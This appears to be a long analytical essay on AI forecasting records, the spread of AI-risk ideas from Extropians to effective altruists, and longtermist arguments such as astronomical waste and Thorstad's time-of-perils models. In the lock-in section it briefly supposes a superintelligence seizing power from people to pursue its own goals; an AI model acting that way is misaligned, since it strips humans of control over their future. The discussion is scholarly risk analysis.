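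Results for individual measures varied widely around the overall figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted.

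Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's computer model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The overall score depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this was a worse measure.

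At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later they were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they had changed their minds far more because of data from METR and Anthropic than because of their own grades.

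Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of the qualitative predictions as on pace, but such predictions are harder to score than numerical ones. The forecasting company FutureSearch had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the story with events a year later and found several close parallels. In both the story and reality, an AI became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and the AI's developer kept its best model from the public. FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many of the details were right, and it moved its own date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

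A survey that asks everyone the same questions in advance avoids some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, run by the website AI Digest. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. Their forecast of the leading AI companies' revenue was further off, at only about half the actual figure.

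### "The AI people" and the failed dates

In April 2026, Dylan Matthews argued in *The AI people have been right a lot* that the people who had worried about AI for longest had earned more trust. As a journalist, he went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and found it dominated by talk of AI risk. He wrote an article warning that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. He now thinks this was a serious mistake. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it.

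Matthews supports his case with the careers of people he met there, such as Chris Olah, who largely founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. He also praises predictions about 2025 that Cotra and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster from the same community, made at the end of 2024. He notes that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion.

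Aschenbrenner's full record is more mixed. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum put AI companies' revenue well behind his forecast and listed his central prediction, AI that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027, as still open. Matthews, as he mentions in the essay, works for Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on AI risk. He claims only that the AI people were right to take seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change a great deal, not that they agreed with one another or got their dates right.

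The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects examples on the other side.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
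| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | 2010 |

All of these people were distinguished scientists, but every deadline passed without the predicted machine. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, after 39 years instead of the predicted ten. Two of the entries are weaker evidence of bad forecasting. Minsky's comes from a magazine interview, and he later said that he had been misquoted. Good gave only a better-than-even chance, which a single miss can't refute.

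The list shows that eminent researchers can be confidently wrong about AI by decades. It can't show how often they are wrong, because the website accepts only predictions that have failed or are still open. It also leaves out people who expected AI advances to come later than they did, such as the superforecasters of 2022 and the researchers who thought AI wouldn't be able to write essays until 2026.

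Matthews's sample has the opposite bias. He remembers the people from 2015 whose bets succeeded, and has less reason to remember anyone whose research failed. He concedes that similar reasoning failed badly for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists active in the 1990s. His examples refute the view he held in 2015, that a forecast this strange wasn't worth taking seriously. They are much weaker evidence that the same people are right to expect superintelligence within a year or two, since none of those people has had the chance to test a forecast like that.

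Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions come closer to a fair sample, because Wang and Potter looked for predictions of every kind and didn't select them by whether they had failed. The median predicted date is 2030, so about half of the predictions can't be scored before then. If human-level AI arrives around that time, many of the people who seemed in 2012 to be making the usual prediction that it was twenty years away will have been roughly right.

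## How the idea passed from transhumanists to effective altruists

The effective altruism conference that Matthews attended in 2015 featured much discussion of AI risk. That discussion had started in the 1990s on a mailing list used mostly by transhumanists, who favour using technology to surpass human biological limits. Over the next two decades, their ideas about superhuman AI reached effective altruists through two institutes, a series of conferences, two blogs and a bestselling book.

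### The Extropian mailing list

The Extropians were libertarian technology enthusiasts who gathered around the philosopher Max More. They hoped that science would let people live indefinitely, and they discussed nanotechnology, uploading and superhuman AI when few academics did. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes reading through the archived forum and repeatedly being surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk was already there.

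The list mattered mainly because of the people who met on it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names most of the people discussed below among its notable members.

| Member | Later part in spreading the idea |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founded the Singularity Institute and started LessWrong |
| Nick Bostrom | Founded the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence* |
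| Anders Sandberg | Joined Bostrom's institute as one of its first researchers |
| Robin Hanson | Wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias and debated Yudkowsky there |
| Ray Kurzweil | Spoke at the Singularity Summits |
| Wei Dai | Wrote a LessWrong comment that Holden Karnofsky later used against the Singularity Institute |

These people never agreed about how to treat dangerous technology. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalls creating a "proactionary principle" to oppose the "disastrous precautionary principle", whereas Yudkowsky now wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The two were still arguing in January 2026, when, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), they joined Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More in an online debate about where AI might lead.

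By the late 1990s, some transhumanists found the movement's libertarian politics a liability. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, describes how Bostrom and others set up new organisations to make transhumanism a serious subject for academics and policymakers. In 2002, the sociologist James Hughes told transhumanists they would win more support if they worked to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. Gleiberman, a hostile critic, sees the later concern with existential risk as a continuation of this rebranding.

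### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at the age of twenty, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible because he expected a superintelligence to be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that intelligence would automatically bring good intentions. The institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are compatible with what people want. According to Longterm Wiki, more than a decade passed before anyone called the problem of building such AI "alignment".

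In a 2002 appeal that Gleiberman quotes, the institute made an argument that effective altruists would recognise. It asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" and answered that the singularity was the most effective way it knew to turn money into good for the greatest number of people. The appeal predates both GiveWell, founded in 2007, and the name "effective altruism", chosen in 2011. But the resemblance is weak evidence that one movement got the idea from the other. GiveWell's founders came from a hedge fund and wanted to know which charities worked, and comparing actions by the total good they do is much older than either group. It seems likelier that the two groups came to reason this way separately and found it easy to talk to each other as a result.

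From 2006 to 2012, the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. It brought together people who otherwise had little reason to meet. David Chalmers spoke there in 2009, before he published his proportionality thesis. In 2010, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis used the Summit to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the first backers of DeepMind. Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, planned to attend that year. In GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, though he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

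### Oxford and the blogs

In 2005 Bostrom brought the subject into Oxford University by persuading James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who was giving the university a very large donation, to pay for a small Future of Humanity Institute. Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* how Bostrom hired Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian, and how both lodged in Derek Parfit's house.

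Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because an EU grant paid for it. By 2010, enhancement seemed likely to matter much less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until AI became the subject of the whole book.

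Toby Ord was the most direct link to effective altruism. He had co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he worked at Bostrom's institute. The institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two ran a joint project on setting global priorities. Someone who came to Oxford to work on poverty could therefore hear the case for reducing existential risk from colleagues in the same building.

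Blogs reached many more people. The Future of Humanity Institute started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about rationality and the future, and Hanson and Yudkowsky became its best-known writers. In late 2008 they debated the intelligence explosion there, and they later published the exchange as a book. It opens with Hanson's post about an imaginary company whose tools keep improving one another. Hanson expected such improvements to spread through the economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

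Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a spin-off in February 2009. Its core was the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, so readers who came for advice on clear thinking also met his arguments about superintelligence. Some of them already gave to GiveWell's charities. One wrote in *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice* that their last donation had gone to a GiveWell charity that fights malaria, whose benefits they thought were much clearer than the Singularity Institute's.

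### Karnofsky against the Singularity Institute

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* because so many people had asked GiveWell about the institute. He explained at length why he would not recommend it, and published the critique only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He made three main objections.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even a Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked an argument from the institute that its AI was safe, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

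Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car or try to trick anyone into following its advice. An agent, by contrast, carries out the action it has chosen. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too. People could then use it to study how to build a safe agent.

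Finally, he argued that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, above all a sudden jump to general AI. Before then, specialised software might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its theory. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but their Summit talks gave him the impression that they disagreed with its views. The organisation had lost about a fifth of a year's budget to theft in 2009. Its work also seemed disconnected from its goals. For example, Karnofsky's (2011) interview notes describe a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet. Both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky rejected the argument, common among supporters,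 that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation when the stakes were so high.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and conceded many of the organisational complaints. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard for anyone to build, but said that not trying would almost guarantee an unfriendly one. The first objection was therefore persuasive only if the tool proposal offered a better alternative.

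Yudkowsky (2012) responded to that proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool powerful enough to plan for people would need a model of the world and of the person it was advising, and that errors in either could cause havoc. He thought building one safely would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. One reader of Muehlhauser's post added that nobody could stop other programmers from building agents. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory, so it would be better to work on security.

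Both sides were partly right. Early language models behaved much like Karnofsky's tools, answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers. But companies soon gave them the ability to act, because an AI that does the work is more useful than one that describes how to do it. Tools turned out to be a step toward agents, as the reader had feared. Karnofsky was more accurate about method, since developers shape their models by training and testing them repeatedly, often with human feedback, and have not waited for a mathematical proof of safety.

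Karnofsky and the institute stayed in contact after the argument. He considered existential risk a promising cause even while advising donors not to give to the institute. Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records the three still comparing their views. By then the Effective Altruism Summit had given them a new place to meet, and Yudkowsky mentioned that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions came from there.

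### Why the word disappeared

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its own name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. When it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A reader of *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad that the institute had dropped "Singularity", a word that had "pretty much lost its meaning" and put strange ideas into newcomers' heads.

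The sale explains when the change happened, but not why so many other people stopped using the word. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that "singularity" had too many senses and had picked up techno-utopian associations irrelevant to his argument. Gleiberman thinks people adopted "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" to distance themselves from the fringe rhetoric of the early movement. These explanations are compatible, since the word's nine meanings and its embarrassing reputation both make it a poor choice for anyone who wants academics to listen.

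The institute changed its work along with its name. It passed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and concentrated on mathematical research. In February, MIRI (2013) described this as a move away from "movement-building". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's better relations with effective altruists and AI researchers to Muehlhauser's years in charge. But its mission stayed the same. The institute had made a much larger change more than a decade earlier, when it went from trying to speed up AI to worrying about it.

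The term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky adopted at Open Philanthropy in 2016, changed more of the idea's substance. It doesn't require a machine that matches people at everything or rewrites its own code, so someone who rejected Good's intelligence explosion could still think transformative AI likely and dangerous. That made the forecast easier to accept and answered part of Karnofsky's 2012 complaint about scenarios with too many assumptions. The intelligence explosion became one possible route to transformative AI, and it is again at the centre of the forecasts for 2027.

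### Readers of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in 2014 and reached people who did not read mailing lists. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, ran a weekly reading group on LessWrong that covered the book section by section.

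Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Rodney Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sandberg recalls that practitioners doubted there was real science in AI safety, which is one reason his colleagues began publishing at AI conferences. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* later described how AI safety went from "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" to a respectable field with teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

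Effective altruists moved towards AI more gradually than this reception might suggest. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey, global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad category, the largest share, 41%, picked the long-term future and existential risk. By 2022, respondents rated AI risk about as highly as global poverty. These surveys can't show how much of the change came from members changing their minds and how much from newcomers who joined because they were already worried about AI.

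### How much was due to deep learning?

Interest in AI also grew because AI improved. Neural networks made a sudden advance in image recognition in 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Effective altruists could have concluded from these events alone that AI deserved more attention.

Arguments persuaded the first people who worried about AI, at a time when the technology itself gave them little reason for alarm. Ough connects the Future of Humanity Institute's turn to AI with the end of an "AI winter" (a period of little progress) in the early 2010s. But Bostrom's AI chapter was already outgrowing his book before then, and Sandberg dates the institute's first conference on AI to January 2011, nearly two years before the advance in image recognition. Yudkowsky had changed his mind a decade earlier.

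Progress in AI explains the later growth much better. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, did not need the Extropians or effective altruism to become alarmed. Fisher and Severini note that he left Google in May 2023 over fears about the future of AI and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction the same month. But other charitable foundations could see the same progress, and most did not move towards AI nearly as early. Effective altruists had colleagues who had been making the argument for years, and they were in the habit of looking for important problems that few others worked on.

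Transhumanists probably had the most influence on which dangers effective altruists worried about. In 2016, people who knew about AI only from the news might have thought first of lost jobs or biased software, but effective altruists were more likely to think of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already described that danger.

### The word returns

The heads of AI companies brought the word "singularity" back into use. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. He expected life to change gradually enough for people to get used to each new wonder. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. His metaphor fits the essay badly, since Vinge's event horizon was the point beyond which nobody could foresee events,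 and Altman predicted AI that could find new insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture on the singularity at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 (reprinted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He quoted Vinge and told economists, bankers and policymakers that there was now convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI was starting to make science and technology advance so fast that people would struggle to keep up. The following month, *Fortune* published a set of articles on the singularity.

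Clark thought AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity. AI systems had supplied core insights for solving long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

This is good evidence that AI can do scientific work, but code is an input to research, and a tenfold increase in code needn't mean ten times as many discoveries. Clark himself predicted that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. So by his own definition, he had evidence of the cause but was still forecasting most of the effect. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much the same acceleration, but they tie their dates to milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is easier to check whether these have been reached than whether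 a singularity has begun.

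## How longtermists turn a forecast into a moral priority

Someone can accept Jack Clark's forecast and still spend their money and career on something else. Longtermists get from such a forecast to a moral priority through a chain of four claims:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of lives, which matter as much as the lives of people today.
2. An event in the next few decades could permanently settle how those lives go, or whether they happen at all.
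3. People alive now can make a good result more likely.
4. Few people are trying to, so an extra person or dollar achieves a lot.

The chain breaks if any one of these is badly wrong, but most of it needs less than a singularity.

| Claim | What it needs | What an intelligence explosion would add |
|---|---|---|
| An enormous future | Humanity survives for a very long time | Digital minds and space settlement much sooner |
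| An event that settles its course | AI able to overpower people, or to keep a dictatorship in power forever | A sudden change, in which rivals have no time to catch up |
| A chance to influence it | Work that makes AI, or the people who control it, safer | A shorter time in which to do the work |
| Few people working on it | Neglect | More neglect, while the forecast still sounds far-fetched |

Thorstad doubts that machines can improve themselves as much as the singularity hypothesis predicts, but he thinks the hypothesis helped move donations from global health towards preventing existential catastrophe.

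### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the future could hold. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could use each one to power 10⁴² computer operations per second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could support 10²⁵ digital minds, and the supercluster could support 10³⁸. Every century of delay in settling it therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

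Bostrom's argument depends on people settling space, but not on digital minds. With ten billion biological people around each star, every second of delay in settling space still prevents over ten trillion lives. Including digital minds makes this number 10¹⁵ times larger.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should care far more about making technology safe than about developing it quickly. If a settled galaxy would last a billion years, delaying settlement by ten million years would lose 1% of the total wellbeing, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that settlement never happens. A ten-year delay would lose only one part in a hundred million. On this view, slowing AI down for a decade would be worthwhile even if it made an existential catastrophe only slightly less likely.

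Toby Ord reached a similar result in a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In his summary for Tremlett's (2025) *Summary thread*, he explains that the value of bringing all future progress forward by a year doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, whereas the value of preventing a catastrophe does. If faster progress also brings forward the end of humanity, it does harm. Longtermists accept this ranking so fully that, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes, they now usually use Bostrom's title to mean a future that never happens, although he used it for the value lost through delay.

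Bostrom's paper mentions the singularity only as a possible reason to hurry. Some people think we have obligations to those who exist or will exist anyway, but no reason to create extra happy people. For them, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from each living person's life, which Bostrom considered comparable to other great tragedies such as world poverty. But if a singularity or a medical breakthrough came soon, some people alive today might live extremely long lives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts. People who see no reason to create extra lives would then have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the deaths of those who grow old waiting.

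### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects more than about a century from now matter most in our most important decisions. They compare the best ways of influencing that future with distributing insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use superintelligence as their main example. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, which they consider very cautious because expert surveys tend to give between 1% and 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That spending would then lower the risk by at least one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each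 $100.

| Expected future lives | A scenario that would justify the number | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Humanity has even a tiny chance of settling the galaxy | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | Biological humans have a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years | 100 |

Even the estimate in the last row is 4,000 times better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard evidence supports the figures for AI. The 1% is probably the least certain, because there is no data on how many AI catastrophes past spending has prevented. AI work comes out worse than bednets only if they combine the smallest future in the table with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. They find that combination unreasonable, but admit that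 the issue is contentious.

Some longtermists describe two ways in which superintelligence could lock in the course of the future. It might take power from people to pursue its own goals. Or a dictator who got it first might use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, then hand control to an AI with the same aims. That AI could copy itself and would never die of old age, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does.

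The dictatorship doesn't seem to require superintelligence. Machines about as capable as human police and soldiers, but perfectly obedient, might be enough to prevent a coup. Neither scenario has to reduce the number of future people, so the argument still works for someone who doesn't think it matters if happy people never come to exist.

Greaves and MacAskill also call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on superintelligence, and spent under $30 million a year on it. They weren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney later pointed out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal version of the view. They left open whether a more expansive version is right.

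### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions but challenges their arithmetic. He argues that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less reason they have to think preventing extinction has astronomical value.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, including this century, is then v(1 − r)/r. That is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

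Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk without changing later risks. The gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century, and it doesn't depend on r, the risk per century. If f is 1% and r is 20%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 19.8%. Humanity is 0.2 percentage points more likely to survive the century, and survival is worth five centuries on average (this one and four more), so the gain is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 of a century. If r were 2%, removing 1% of this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by only a tenth as much, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would still be 0.01 of a century.

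A hundredth of a century is a year of everything humanity does, which is a great deal of value but not an astronomical amount. To get an astronomical amount, longtermists usually need the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. If the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, the gain becomes

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·S,

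where S is the value of a future at the lower risk. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, S is 9,999 centuries. With f at 1%, r at 20% and the danger ending after this century, the second part is 0.01 × 0.2 × 9,999, or about 20 centuries. That is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk.

The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher. All figures are in centuries of value.

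| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | 16 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should make the time they have as good as possible.

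Even at a very low risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would last only about a million years on average, which is no more than the smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table. The larger futures require an even lower risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, at which humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a billion years.

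### Could superintelligence end the danger?

Longtermists have offered several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, before he wrote *Situational Awareness*, that richer societies would spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology, which safety research can also create, and that each country would rather leave the cost to others. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but much less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there.

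That leaves superintelligence, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote but sets aside as too large a subject for the paper. It is probably the best candidate, because no other proposed change is both large enough and soon enough. Many longtermists also consider it the largest danger. Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six and attributes almost two-thirds of it to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's.

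Bringing the risk down to 0.01% per century takes more than surviving the arrival of superintelligence. If misaligned AI accounts for two-thirds of a 20% risk and is a danger only once, the remaining third, about 6.7%, still recurs every century. The gain then rises from 0.01 to 0.03 centuries, which is three times as much, compared with 2,000 times as much if the risk fell to 0.01%. To reach 0.01%, superintelligence would also have to prevent nearly every other catastrophe for thousands of centuries, including engineered pandemics and any dangerous AI that someone builds later.

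According to Thorstad, Bostrom suggests that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage such risks. An entity with that much power could also impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore requires AI to make civilisation extremely stable, but not in a terrible form. A smaller intelligence explosion that speeds up research tenfold and then fades might make things worse, because it would bring new weapons sooner without a permanent defence against them.

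The evidence for a steep and lasting fall in risk is weak, but the longtermist argument doesn't require such a fall to be likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence lowers the risk to 0.01% after this century, and that the risk otherwise stays at 20%. The expected gain is then about 0.21 centuries, which is 21 times the gain under constant risk. This makes the argument harder to refute, but most of the expected gain comes from an outcome that probably won't happen.

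Digital minds offer another way around Thorstad's result. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁴ digital lives per century, 10,000 times its biological population. If every century after this one were 10,000 times as valuable, removing 1% of this century's risk would be worth about 80 centuries like this one, even if the risk stayed at 20% per century forever. Thorstad's models include growth in value, but it starts from today's level and is gradual. A sudden jump would require digital minds that are conscious and have good lives, and technological change fast enough to create them before an existential catastrophe.

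### Do we live at the most influential time?

If the danger is about to peak, people alive today have extraordinary influence over the future. MacAskill (2020) found this claim unlikely in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. He used "influence" to mean how much good someone can expect to do by spending money or effort now instead of saving it for later.

MacAskill's main reason for doubt was the number of other people there could be. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, which is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill noted that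 for a well-run medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance, this ratio is about three. The arguments about superintelligence were informal, so he thought it more likely that they contained a mistake than that the claim was true.

He also argued that influence has grown over time because people have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves and knew nothing about most existential risks, so they would have done better to pass their money on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass our money on to people who will know more than we do.

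Karnofsky replied in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this century is unusual even without considering the details of AI. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the earliest people who will ever live. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for another 80 centuries or so. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years, which gives each of the next hundred centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important.

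His own estimate for this century was 15% to 30%. Getting there from one in 1,000 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 180 to 430, which is strong evidence but far weaker than a factor of ten million. Karnofsky's starting point seems better, because an event that fixes a civilisation's course has to happen before most of its people are born. MacAskill accepted that our early position and rapid growth are strong evidence that we are influential, but he thought they pointed to the next few thousand years, not to the people alive now.

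AI has improved a great deal since this exchange, but that supports only part of Karnofsky's estimate. He multiplied three probabilities: a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events if it arrived, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a civilisation lasting billions of years. The product is about 17%, and it would rise only to 25% if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century. Better test scores and faster AI research provide little evidence about the other two probabilities.

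MacAskill's argument for waiting depends more directly on the date. People in 2200 may be much wiser, but they can't influence an event that happened in 2030. He has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had changed his mind about timelines. He takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years and now regards AI as the main thing to focus on.

### Tiny probabilities and cluelessness

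One donor has only a minute chance of changing the future, even if society as a whole can change it. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. At that rate, a $10,000 donation, a millionth as much, would reduce it by one in 100 billion. Multiplying that probability by 10²⁴ lives still gives 10 trillion expected lives, but many people doubt that they should act on such a calculation.

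Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble would save a thousand times as many people on average, but it would almost certainly fail and leave the 1,000 to die. Refusing it also has awkward consequences. The certain option and the long shot can be linked by a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of success and a much larger prize than the last. Anyone who prefers the certain option to the final long shot must at some step refuse a slightly smaller chance of success, however much larger the prize. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards trusting the expected-value calculation, though they count this among the weakest points in their case.

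The objection has less force if the chance of an AI catastrophe is around 10%, because the argument no longer depends on an unlikely catastrophe. But a donor's chance of preventing it may still be tiny. People accept similar odds when they vote or join a protest, where many small contributions add up. That comparison supports donating only if the combined effort has a decent chance of working.

Cluelessness is a different problem, in which a donor knows that their action could have enormous effects but has no idea whether those effects would be good. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spent their money spreading Christianity by force because they had no conception of what science would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, and that work meant to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

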